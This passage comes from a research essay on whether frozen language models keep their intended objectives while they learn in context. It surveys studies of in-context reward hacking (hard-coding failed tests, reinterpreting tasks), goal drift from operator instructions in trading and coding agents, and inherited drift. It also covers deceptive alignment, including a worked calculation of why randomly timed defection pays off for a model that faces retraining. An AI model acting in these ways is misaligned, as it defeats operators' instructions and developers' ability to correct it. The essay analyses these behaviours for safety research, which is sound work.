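On MineSweeper, a game of finding hidden mines, this model solved 44.1% of boards at the first attempt, while a model trained by the best ordinary reinforcement-learning method solved 52.0%. Within three attempts, the first model solved 74.4% and the second 55.1%. The first model also kept its advantage on boards harder than those in training.

Jiang and colleagues tested transfer to new kinds of task using household chores in a text-based simulation. They trained a model on four types of chore, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and held back two others. Their model did better on both than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. However, one of the new chores, cooling an object and putting it somewhere, is close to a chore in the training set. The researchers claim transfer only to harder versions of a task or to fairly similar tasks.

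Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used the same general approach but with test tasks that differed more from the training tasks. They trained language models on five games (rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack) and tested them on mazes and on Mastermind, a code-breaking game. Each model attempted the same maze or code three times, with its earlier attempts in context. Training rewarded it for the number of successful attempts. The table gives success rates on the tasks that each group kept out of training.

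| New task | Before this training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training across attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and place it | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Find two objects and place them | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |
| Maze, third attempt | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind, third attempt | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Ordinary training on the same five games made the model worse at Mastermind. That training scored each attempt separately, so it did not reward learning from one attempt to the next. Training that scored three attempts together produced a way of learning that worked in a new game. In both games, the model's success rate also rose with each attempt while its weights stayed fixed. Lin and colleagues found that larger models gained more, mostly on the third attempt.

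Five games provide limited evidence of generalisation. Mastermind resembles Wordle, since in both the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. In mazes, the advantage over ordinary training was only ten percentage points. On its third attempt, after two failures, the model explored only slightly more than the ordinarily trained model, visiting an average of 1.48 new positions compared with 1.27.

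Using new games matters because a model can do well on familiar ones without learning anything during the run. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) describes this risk for a model that writes instructions based on past attempts. If the model is trained and tested on one type of task, it can memorise good instructions for that type and repeat them. The study therefore uses different types of task for training and testing.

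Results with simulated robot arms are more mixed. *METTA* (2026) reports success rates above 50% on Meta-World tasks that its agent had not seen in training, though the agent has a memory network that can be trained at test time, so this is not a clear case of fixed weights. The agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did almost perfectly on new variations of single skills but failed on five new manipulation tasks. It could adapt to a new reward for reaching hidden targets, which required only movements it already knew. A learner may therefore be able to pursue a new objective with familiar skills even if it cannot learn a new skill.

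These successes are evidence about the model's objectives as well as its abilities. A model that had learned to pursue something specific to Wordle or Blackjack is very unlikely to have broken 59% of the Mastermind codes. Training on several games helps to separate the goal of completing the task from goals that work in only one game, much as the episodes with independent b separate the two features. Broad training therefore gives the developer a better reason to expect the model to pursue the intended objective in new conditions.

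But varying the tasks does not remove a proxy that all of them share. Shah and colleagues note that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. In their example, a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic learns to book restaurants for a user who has always met her friends there. It could still have learned this from thousands of users with different friends, tastes and diaries, because none of them had yet wanted to avoid restaurants.

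Better learning can make a shared proxy more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of its environment and another of the reward each outcome brings. If the reward model is wrong, improving the environment model makes the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. The same happens with the two-feature agent, whose true reward falls from 0.16 to 0.02 when it averages over four pulls of each arm instead of one.

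The success rates in the table cannot rule out a proxy of this kind. In Lin and colleagues' mazes, for example, a message congratulates the model when it arrives at the goal. A model that tries to reach the goal and one that tries to obtain the message would follow the same route and get the same score. To tell them apart, someone would have to move the message to a different square from the goal and see where the frozen model learns to go.

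## Experiments on language models whose behaviour changes with context

Unlike the game agents with fixed policies, a language model gets much of its goal from the text in its context, which grows as the model works. Researchers can therefore keep the weights fixed, let the context build up, and measure whether the model's behaviour has changed by the end.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a change in belief by comparing the probability that a model gives answer y to question x when its context is empty, p(y | x, ∅), with the probability after it has accumulated context c, p(y | x, c). If the two differ, the context has changed the model's stated belief. The same comparison works for the model's actions, but it does not reveal the cause of a change.

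### Four explanations of one change

Suppose an operator tells a model to manage an investment fund for maximum profit. After thirty simulated quarters, the model is buying shares in companies with low emissions instead, though its weights have not changed. At least four explanations are possible.

- The model has a new inner objective. It now works towards lower emissions and would look for another way to lower them if it could not buy those shares.
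- The model is imitating a pattern. Its context contains many purchases of low-emission shares, and it produces another one.
- The model reads its task differently. Messages from shareholders have led it to treat low emissions as part of what the operator wants.
- The model has lost the instruction. The sentence about profit is now tens of thousands of tokens back and has little effect on what the model writes.

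Conclusion A holds in every case, but the remedies differ. Clearer wording should help a model that has misread its task, but not one that is copying its own past purchases. A new objective would be the most worrying case, because the model could pursue it in situations very different from the old ones.

### Rewards in the context

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) shows a frozen language model getting better at something its context specifies. The researchers used GPT-4.1 without training it further. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. After each attempt, the researchers added the attempt to the prompt, along with numbers labelled "Reward". GPT-4.1 itself produced these numbers under a different prompt, rating each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24.

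The model solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts per problem. Sampling answers independently and choosing the best with a perfect checker solved 49%. The model was given only its own ratings, never a perfect checker's results. Those ratings are a proxy for success, but in this task success rose along with them.

Imitation alone does not explain the improvement. Performance fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, even though the model could still copy its earlier attempts. It also fell when the prompt kept only the last three attempts. In another test, the model tried to write the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training data ended, and was rewarded for overlap with the real abstract. Its score was still rising after 200 attempts, while other methods levelled off early, so it was getting information from the rewards that it could not have remembered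 from training.

The model's objective came from the prompt, so these results do not mean that it formed one of its own. In the main version of the method, the prompt alternately asked for an answer unlike any before and for the best answer in light of the most highly rewarded ones. A model that follows instructions well would do both. Training had supplied the ability to pursue the objective, and Song and colleagues left open how further training would affect that ability. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, had earlier found that models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters could learn classification tasks from rewards in context, but the process was unstable and the models had limited ability to reason about their errors.

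### Feedback that is wrong

A model that improves by responding to feedback can also get worse when the feedback is bad. In one form of this, called in-context reward hacking, a model exploits flawed feedback over repeated revisions and departs from the behaviour its developers wanted, with no change to its weights. Pan and colleagues described it in 2024, as did McKee-Reid and colleagues. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since measured it in programming tasks and tested whether training reduces it.

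In the experiment, a model writes a program, and the environment runs it on a few public tests and shows the model one that failed. The model can then revise the program up to eight times. To make the feedback wrong, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two public tests. Suppose the problem is to add two numbers, and the tests expect 3 for the inputs 1 and 2, and 7 for the inputs 2 and 5. After the swap, the environment reports that 1 and 2 should give 7, so a model that wrote the correct program, a + b, sees it fail.

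Chen and colleagues tried this on 184 problems with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six solved fewer problems as the revisions went on. They sorted the errors into three main kinds, illustrated here with the addition problem. In hard coding, the model adds a line that returns 7 whenever the inputs are 1 and 2. In logic overfitting, it changes the general rule to fit the test, perhaps by adding 4 to every small sum. In semantic drifting, it reinterprets the problem as a different calculation, such as a + 3b, which also gives 7.

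Semantic drifting accounted for 40–70% of errors in most of the models, so a changed reading of the task best explains much of the effect. That reading is reasonable, since a programmer whose output disagrees with an official test should usually suspect the program. The models are unlikely to have lost the instruction, because for most of them the largest fall came at the first revision, when the context was still short. GPT-5 often undid its changes as soon as a correct test appeared, which a model with a lasting new objective would be less likely to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often added new errors to earlier ones.

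The researchers then examined two smaller models before and after reinforcement learning. The training reward was the share of hidden, correct tests that a program passed. The table gives the number of errors of each kind on the problems with swapped tests.

| Model and training | Hard coding | Logic overfitting | Semantic drifting | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B, original | 9 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 61 |
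| After reinforcement learning | 40 | 70 | 82 | 4 | 196 |
| With swapped tests in training | 23 | 45 | 45 | 6 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 73 | 67 | 89 | 0 | 229 |
| After reinforcement learning | 435 | 171 | 249 | 0 | 855 |
| With swapped tests in training | 15 | 6 | 64 | 0 | 85 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the problem worse. As long as the tests in training were correct, satisfying a failed test and solving the stated problem went together, like the two features of the bandit. When Chen and colleagues added cases with swapped tests, which separate the two, the errors fell to 119 and 85. These cases made up about a third of the enlarged training set.

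With ordinary training, the Qwen model's success rate on the swapped tests dropped from 47.0% to 41.4% over the revisions. With swapped tests in training, it rose by 2.8 points to 50.5%. The frozen model had learned a better way of responding to feedback, which carried over to test runs much longer than the training attempts. The same model did slightly worse on a separate set of programming problems, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to accept correct feedback.

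These counts should be treated with some caution because GPT-5 classified the errors, although it agreed with the researchers on 47 of the 50 examples they classified by hand. The counts are also totals, not rates. A model that programs better writes more correct programs and so has more of them to spoil, which may account for part of the rise after ordinary training. This would not obviously explain why hard coding grew from about a third of the Qwen model's errors to half.

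Even correct public tests may cover too little. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between public and private scores widened as models spent more steps optimising code. Asking the models to review their work helped in a narrow range of cases on one benchmark and did not help consistently on another.

The amount of harm also depends on where the text goes afterwards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a misleading explanation within one conversation may spoil only one answer, while a misleading instruction that someone saves in a shared prompt can affect a class of later answers. A system with frozen weights can therefore acquire a lasting fault, stored in text outside the model.

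### Goals that drift over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied how agents behave when their context favours a goal other than the one they were assigned. The agents managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, told them either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. They then received news reports and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to change. The agents were two Claude 3.5 models and two GPT-4o models, which their developers had already trained to be helpful and follow instructions.

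The researchers measured drift by comparing the share of its budget that an agent invested in suitable stocks under pressure with the share it invested in a run without pressure. An agent that invested 80% without pressure and 60% with it had a drift score of 0.2. After 30 quarters, agents that were supposed to pursue profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents that were supposed to reduce emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37.

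A stronger system prompt, with instructions to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every model. Part of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since an order to maximise profit leaves open what to do when the fund's own stakeholders object.

The agents had more trouble when they had to change course. In a second experiment, the system prompt told them to pursue profit for a while as a step towards lower emissions, and then to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, some with a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens. All the agents were worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

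Arike and colleagues used this experiment to test two of the four explanations. To test whether the agents were losing track of the instruction as the context grew, they replaced the whole first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the instruction explains little of the drift. To test for imitation, they kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced the agent's own replies and actions with a meaningless sentence. Drift rose with the number of these meaningless replies, and it tended to be greatest in the models that had drifted most before.

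The researchers call this evidence for imitation only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Another weakness of the test is that an agent that copies a meaningless sentence buys nothing, and so receives the maximum drift score without pursuing any goal. The result shows that a long pattern can dominate a model's output, but not that copying explains why the agents bought the wrong stocks.

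### Inheriting another agent's drift

A later experiment tests imitation more directly. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading simulation with newer models from 2025 and a slightly different score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T.

S is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that do not, and T is the total. A fund with 70% in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.3. Under pressure alone, the newer models scored almost exactly zero for 30 quarters, but GPT-4o mini still drifted.

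The researchers then let GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 quarters and had each newer model take over, with GPT-4o mini's whole record in its context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, now generally increased the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. The instruction and the kind of pressure hadn't changed, so the difference came from the record and the inherited portfolio.

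This supports the imitation explanation but does not suggest that the models had adopted a new goal. In a version where the agent had to switch goals after 32 quarters, most of the models that took over put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. A model that had come to prefer the old stocks would presumably have bought more of them. Many also identified the correct goal in their messages, so they had not lost the instruction.

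The wording of the system prompt also mattered. GPT-5-mini kept fully to its goal only when the prompt stated explicitly that its budget included the stocks the fund already held. Without that sentence, it may not have understood that it was supposed to sell them, so some of the apparent drift came from how it interpreted the prompt.

How often a model followed its system prompt over a contradicting user message did not predict how well it resisted drift. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so next most often, yet Qwen3-235B was among the models that drifted most after a takeover. The Gemini models usually followed the user, but they adopted the new goal at once when the researchers rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal after the rewrite, while the version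 of Claude that writes out its reasoning before it acts usually switched.

The size of the effect also depends on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, agents ordered a hospital queue by insurance status while messages urged them to order it by medical need. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers think this may be partly because the task was simpler, since the agents only had to sort a list.

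Neither team trained a model further, so these studies do not show whether training would reduce drift. The newer models' resistance to pressure is consistent with such an effect, but their developers changed many other things as well. Both simulations also offered only two goals. An agent that switched goals had no chance to show whether it would pursue the new one by unfamiliar means, which would be the best evidence for a new objective.

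### Drift towards trained values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents under a system prompt rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Each agent completed twelve programming requests, and in some runs comments in the code argued for the other value. The researchers also reversed the roles, so that the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The agents' drift from the rule depended on which value it favoured. This might not be expected if a long context simply weakened a model's instructions, whatever they were.

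When the rule favoured speed, GPT-5 mini broke it in no runs at the start and in every run by the ninth request. It drifted far less when the rule favoured security. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy when the rule told them to keep full user records, but they hardly ever drifted away from privacy. Arike and colleagues had noticed something similar, as the messages that worked best on their agents appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest. Developers train models to have these values, so the agents seem to have moved from the operator's instruction towards something training had already favoured.

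Forgetting could produce the same pattern, because a model that forgot the rule would fall back on its usual habits, which probably include protecting data. But then the agents should also have broken the rule when no comments argued against it, and in the privacy experiment GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 almost never did. The results were less clear in an experiment about storing passwords in code, where GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule more often over time even without such comments. A separate check did not confirm that these violations were deliberate, so they may have been mistakes.

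The agents may also have reinterpreted their task. Some comments appeared to come from colleagues or regulators, and a model could take them as information about what the organisation now wanted. The study did not distinguish this explanation from a stronger preference for security, or test whether more training would change the result.

This is further evidence against conclusion B, since past training seems to have influenced where the agents drifted. But training did not keep them following a legitimate instruction, and it did not always favour the safer value. For example, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

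### What pretraining leaves in place

Experiments with less realistic tasks show the influence of training more exactly. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two groups with meaningless names, "Baz" and "Rud". If each pair is plotted as a point on a grid, a straight line separates the groups, and the model has to work out where the line is from labelled examples. The researchers gave two copies of Llama 3 8B the same examples in the same order. One copy saw them in its context, with its weights fixed, while the other was fine-tuned on them, meaning that its weights were trained further.

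Both copies became about equally accurate, but they made different errors. The frozen model's answers were biased towards the diagonal, the line that separates pairs by which number is larger. The line that best fitted its answers was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60 degrees. The model also tended to give a new pair the label of an earlier pair that shared one of its numbers. Traces of both biases remained after 200 examples of each group. The fine-tuned model was also biased, but less strongly towards the diagonal.

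The prompt contained nothing about comparing numbers. The habit probably came from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text. The researchers found similar habits in models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Learning in context thus stayed closer to what earlier training had favoured than learning by changing the weights did.

The same study contains an unusually clear case of imitation. When the examples strictly alternated between the two groups, the model continued the alternation regardless of the numbers. If the last example was a Rud, it labelled every new pair a Baz, even a pair that its context had labelled Rud. A pattern that took eight examples to repeat had little or no effect. The model gave these answers because its weights made it follow a simpler regularity than the intended one, not because it had forgotten the task or acquired a preference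 for Baz.

This weakens the case for a new inner objective when a context contains many similar actions, as the trading records did. But the experiment covered only small classification problems and models of at most 27 billion parameters, so it cannot show how much of the drift in a long agent task comes from imitation.

### Training a model to use its context

Before freezing a model, developers can also influence how much it relies on its context. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models to translate from English with up to five translated sentences in the prompt. The loss always rewarded the correct translation of a new sentence, but the researchers varied how closely the sentences in the prompt resembled that sentence.

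When the example sentences in the prompt were chosen at random, the model learned to translate mainly from its weights. The examples rarely helped during training, so there was little pressure to use them, and the model's ability to use them declined over time. Later, even a closely matching example in the prompt made almost no difference. With such a match available, this model did worse than one trained with no examples in its prompt.

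Choosing the most similar sentences had the opposite drawback. The model used close matches well but translated less well without them, and it was more inclined to copy. To test for copying, the researchers put a paraphrase of the new sentence in the prompt and shuffled the translations so that each sentence had the wrong one. A model using similarity would follow the translation next to the paraphrase, while one copying blindly might copy any of them. Training on similar sentences raised the score for blind copying.

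The best results came from mixing training prompts with random example sentences, prompts with similar ones, and prompts with one similar sentence among random ones. A model trained on this mixture had to learn when an example was relevant. It translated well with or without a close match, and the method also worked for writing database queries and for turning spoken-style requests into a formal representation.

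The loss and the pool of labelled sentences were the same in each case, but the frozen models learned from their prompts in different ways. The situations in which the loss was computed during training had shaped how each model learned.

Malu and colleagues studied short, fixed tasks with no agents and no conflict between goals. Chen and colleagues' training with swapped tests comes closer to that setting, because it taught models when to distrust something in their context. The training removed nearly all the crude shortcuts, but 64 of the Qwen model's 85 remaining errors were semantic drifting, in which the model changed its interpretation of the problem.

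## What could constrain the learner while it runs

Training on swapped tests taught a model to distrust some of its feedback, but Chen and colleagues had to anticipate that fault before freezing the weights. An unanticipated fault needs a remedy that works after release. People can monitor the model and change it, and a signal within the run might also penalise the learner when it goes wrong.

### Retraining on the new tasks

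In *What is inner alignment?*, Leike argues that simple techniques can deal with a learner whose implicit reward function is wrong for its new tasks. Developers who have a reward function they trust on those tasks can resume training there. To do this, they need a reliable way to evaluate the model's behaviour and a way to detect when the tasks have changed, so that they know when to stop trusting the model and the reward function. Where mistakes are dangerous, the model must also explore safely, staying out of harmful situations until it is updated. Leike sees an advantage in these requirements, because developers need good evaluation anyway to choose the right training objective.

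Retraining can correct the two-feature agent's preference. With its weights frozen at 1/2 on a and 1/2 on b, the agent prefers the arm at (0, 3) to the better arm at (1, 0). Suppose the developer notices that a and b now vary independently, unfreezes the weights and resumes training with a as the reward. Every episode then distinguishes a from b, so the agent comes to prefer the better arm after 0.69 units of time, or about 14 gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.05.

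But suppose she can't measure a on the new machines and asks people to rate the results instead. They learned to judge on the old machines, where a and b were equal, and they score each pull as (a + b)/2. The agent's estimate already matches this score on every machine, so the loss is zero and retraining changes nothing. The remedy fails if the reward function contains the same mistake as the agent.

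Leike acknowledges that speed is another weakness. Developers often use a reward model, a network trained to predict people's judgements. If the tasks change and the developers don't update the reward model, the agent learns to score highly for behaviour that people would not approve of. Leike says that earlier work on Atari games demonstrated this. The agent can also change the tasks itself, since it gets more reward by making high-reward situations more common. His standard example is a recommender system that increases engagement by shifting a platform's audience towards people who are naturally more engaged. The tasks might then change faster than anyone updates the reward model.

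Suppose collecting ratings and retraining take two weeks, and the developers release a new version every four weeks. The version in use will have learned from tasks between two and six weeks old, or four on average. Releasing new versions continuously would reduce the average only to two weeks. Each release may also change the tasks by attracting different users.

Releasing retrained models more often does not help within a short run. The slot-machine agent, for example, settles on an arm in about ten pulls, long before anyone could retrain it. Leike's requirement of safe exploration is meant to cover this period, but the model has to meet it on new tasks with the weights it already has. This part of the remedy therefore relies on trained behaviour generalising to those tasks, which was already in doubt.

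### Which model an update changes

Developers commonly save records of a model's use and train a new version on them. If the old version is still running, this training does not affect it, and it continues to compute its next state from the old weights θ*.

An operator could load the new weights, θ′, into a run that is already under way. The next step would then be

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t); θ′),

where h(t−1) is a state that the old weights produced. This can go wrong even if both versions are good. Suppose the old slot-machine agent counts evidence for the left arm as positive, and the new one, trained from different starting weights, counts it as negative. Each does well alone. If the new weights inherit a counter at +8, they treat strong evidence for the left arm as strong evidence for the right.

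Language models avoid some of this difficulty because a new version can read the text that an old one left. But the text may also carry the old version's errors. As described earlier, Menon and colleagues found that some models resisted pressure on their own but drifted after taking over GPT-4o mini's record.

One participant in the debate about Byrnes's views suggested treating a whole line of models as the learner. People complain about one version, the developers respond, and the next version behaves differently. This fairly describes how a product improves. Although it implies that a training loss keeps putting pressure on the line as a whole, it doesn't imply that any frozen version is under that pressure during a run.

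### Weight updates during use

A system could also change its own weights while people use it. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), built a version of the design mentioned earlier, in which a second network reads a document and outputs extra weights for a language model. Their starting point was a slower method called context distillation. It adjusts a model so that it answers questions without a document in the same way as the original model answers with the document in its context. If θ stands for the original weights and Δ for the change, the aim is

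p(answer | question; θ + Δ) ≈ p(answer | question, document; θ).

Finding Δ normally takes a separate round of training for each document. *Doc-to-LoRA* instead trains the second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce Δ directly. Here Δ is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which represents an adjustment to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an adapter of rank 8 needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

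Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 20 million texts, each with five question-and-answer pairs, and it can process a new document in less than a second. In a test that hides one fact in a long text, it stored the fact almost perfectly even when the text was more than four times as long as the language model could read. The researchers hope the method will allow frequent knowledge updates and personalised chat behaviour. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* contrasts the method with fine-tuning, the conventional way to give a model lasting memory, which takes far more resources.

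The update is meant only to match what the original model would have done with the document. Suppose the document is the rulebook of a new board game, and the model misunderstands what counts as winning. An ideal adapter would reproduce that misunderstanding without the rulebook, because the formula doesn't compare the model's answer with what the author of the rules meant. The mistake could also last longer than it would in a prompt, because it stays as long as the operator keeps the adapter.

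A different loss would produce different updates. gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes an approach called fast weights, in which one network takes a few examples of a problem and outputs the parameters of another network. Training rewards the first network according to how well the second performs, so these updates are optimized for performance rather than for imitating an earlier answer.

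Some systems would keep running a training algorithm throughout their use. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, considers this a likely design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle new problems about as flexibly as people do. He describes a system that could not do the second half of its work on a question without what it learned during the first half.

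If a model keeps updating its weights during use, a loss does exert direct pressure on it, but the effect depends on the loss. Suppose the green-light agent keeps updating its weights to reduce its error in predicting which colour comes next. It will get better at forecasting turquoise light. But if it already values turquoise above green, the updates may not change that, because an agent can predict both colours perfectly whichever it prefers.

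### Behaving well because an update may come

An update that hasn't happened yet can also influence a frozen model, if the model predicts it. On Hubinger and colleagues' nine-square grid, the agent goes to corner A during training only to avoid an update that would stop it from reaching corner B later. A deployed model could reason the same way about its developers' next round of retraining, and the loss would then affect its behaviour without any gradient step.

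Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update, or it has no reason to protect that objective from change. It must know something about what the developers select for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end at some point, since otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.

Keeping the model uncertain about when updates happen does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the agent on the grid, which faces updates only after the first two of its five episodes, cannot tell which episode it is in. If it always goes to B, the first update changes it and it reaches B once. If it never does, it reaches B zero times. If it goes to B with probability one half each time, it does so in the first episode half the time and for the first time in the second a quarter of the time, and either way an update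 then stops it after one visit. In the remaining quarter of cases, it passes both training episodes and averages 1.5 visits in the other three. Its overall average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.125 visits,

so taking a chance is better for its own objective than either fixed policy.

Expecting to be retrained may therefore restrain a model for a while, but it also means that developers can't tell from the model's good behaviour whether it shares their objective or is waiting to pursue a different one. When a model does misbehave, an update may not correct its objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the update could instead improve the model's planning until it no longer makes mistakes that anyone detects.

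### Pain as a signal that planning cannot dismiss

Natural selection shaped the human brain over many generations, but as gwern puts it, evolution plays no role at "runtime". Selection cannot intervene when someone touches a hot pan. It can only change how common certain genes are in later generations, much as developers can train a successor model.

gwern suggests that pain fills this gap. In the terms used here, pain would be an enforcement mechanism, a signal at inference time that penalises departures from the intended objective and that the inner learner cannot switch off. Injury rarely kills at once, so reproductive success gives slow and infrequent feedback about it. Pain gives feedback within a second.

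A painless warning could provide the same information as pain, so gwern asks why pain has to hurt. He compares hunger and thirst to a pop-up message, which a person can usually dismiss after thinking about it, whereas pain keeps interrupting. He contrasts this with a mind imagined by the researcher Morsella, which would enjoy running across burning sand to reach water because running was the right thing to do. gwern objects that the plan might be wrong, since the sand might be hotter than expected or there might be no water. A mind that felt good about whatever its plan recommended would get no warning against the plan.

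Pain weighs against an action whether or not a person's plan allows for it. People can still accept pain to get vaccinated, or to saw off a trapped hand and save their lives. But if the pain keeps recurring and the expected benefit never arrives, it eventually changes their behaviour.

The best evidence for this account comes from people who lack part of the pain system. Leprosy and diabetes can deaden nerves, and patients then injure themselves without noticing. Members of the Marsili family have a genetic mutation that partly damages their sense of pain, so they feel it only briefly and suffer broken bones and scars. People with pain asymbolia feel pain but don't find it unpleasant, and gwern reports that they maim and kill themselves. Their case suggests that information about damage isn't enough to protect people unless it also motivates them to act.

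The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build an artificial substitute for pain. According to gwern's account, his team made computerised gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned patients who could not feel pain. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had an immediate benefit. When the team added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it back on.

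Stronger shocks would not have helped. Suppose a patient values finishing a job at 5, the shock at −8, and switching the device off at −1. Doing the job with the device on is worth −3 to him, so he stops. Switching it off and then doing the job is worth 4, and would still be worth 4 if the shock were −800. The penalty affects his choice only if he can't reach the switch.

Pain also covers only part of what evolution selected for. It tracks damage to the body, and gwern describes it as anchoring plans to bodily integrity. Contraception reduces reproduction without causing injury, so pain doesn't discourage it. Pain can also occur without a useful cause, as in chronic pain. Even in humans, enforcement is a limited safeguard against certain errors and does not align a person's goals with reproductive success.

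### Designed drives and two levels of reward

Byrnes describes human drives by imagining Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a reward function made of innate drives. Injury causes pain, and sweet food gives pleasure that depends on how hungry they are. Ev tests her humans on the African savannah, adjusts the design, and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

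The drives still work at the end, but people now drink cola and explore video games while sitting indoors. Some care intensely about fashions that Ev could not have predicted. Others dislike their drives and change them, for instance by taking Ozempic to reduce hunger, much as Brand's patients did with the switch. Byrnes concludes that developers who carefully design an AI's drives should still expect to be surprised by what it ends up caring about.

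Gwern takes an AI example of a slow signal constraining a fast one from Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. The true goal was to win matches, but a win or loss gives very little information about the many actions that led to it, so each agent learned from internal rewards for events within the game, such as captures and attacks. After each set of matches, a second process compared the 30 agents by their match results, replaced weaker agents with altered copies of better ones, and changed how much internal reward each event gave.

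Suppose one agent gets a large internal reward for attacking opponents. It may become very good at attacking while its team keeps losing. Comparing match results reveals this problem, which the internal reward cannot show, and a variant of a winning agent then replaces the losing one.

One objective clearly corrected another here, but this happened during training. Both processes worked by changing the agents between or after matches. If the researchers freeze the final agents, both processes stop, and an agent that attacks too much on an unfamiliar map will keep doing so. The experiment supports gwern's point that a slow, accurate signal can improve a fast one, but it doesn't give a frozen agent anything like pain.

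### The regress objection

Pain affects what a person does now and also changes the brain, so the person is more careful next time. The second effect is similar to a weight update, which a frozen model can't have. A pain-like signal can reach the model only as part of its input.

One objection is that training also fixed how the model responds to the signal, so that response may fail on new tasks like any other trained behaviour. Developers could add a second signal that penalises the model for ignoring the first, but the weights would determine the response to that as well. This problem has already appeared in Shah and colleagues' agent with the coloured spheres, which observed a negative reward at each wrong sphere but kept following the bot that led it there.

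Defenders of the idea can reply that a simple signal tied to something observable leaves less room for error, because a model that has to avoid setting off an alarm needs to recognise only the alarm, while one that has to infer what people want must interpret new situations correctly.

The two-feature bandit can test this reply. Give the agent a damage alarm, s, which is 1 when a pull causes damage and 0 otherwise. Damage costs 3, so the true reward is a − 3s, and the agent's estimate becomes

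estimate = u·a + v·b − w·s.

As in the original example, b equals a throughout training, so u and v both end at 1/2. The alarm goes off in a share q of training pulls, independently of a. If w starts at zero, gradient flow gives

dw/dt = q(3 − w), so w = 3(1 − e^(−qt)).

With enough training, w gets close to 3. The developer then freezes the weights and gives the agent the same choice between arms at (1, 0) and (0, 3), except that the second arm now also causes damage every time. Without the alarm, the agent would value the arms at 0.5 and 1.5 and choose the harmful one. With the alarm, the second value falls to −1.5, and the agent correctly chooses the first arm even though its weight on b is still wrong. The same weight on the alarm works on every other machine too, because the alarm always means the same thing. The example therefore supports the reply.

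The example also shows that the reply requires the agent to experience alarms in training. If they occur in 1% of pulls, w takes about 41 units of time to reach 1, the level at which the agent starts to avoid the harmful arm. An alarm that is too rare in training has little effect on the frozen agent, however serious the damage.

Even a simple signal can have a proxy. Suppose a red lamp came on with every alarm in training. If both weights start at zero, training splits the total weight of 3 equally between the alarm and the lamp, 1.5 each. On a new machine without the lamp, the alarm has only half its intended effect. The agent would then value a damaging arm at (0, 5) at 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 and choose it over the safe arm at 0.5. With the full weight of 3 on the alarm, it would have chosen the safe arm.

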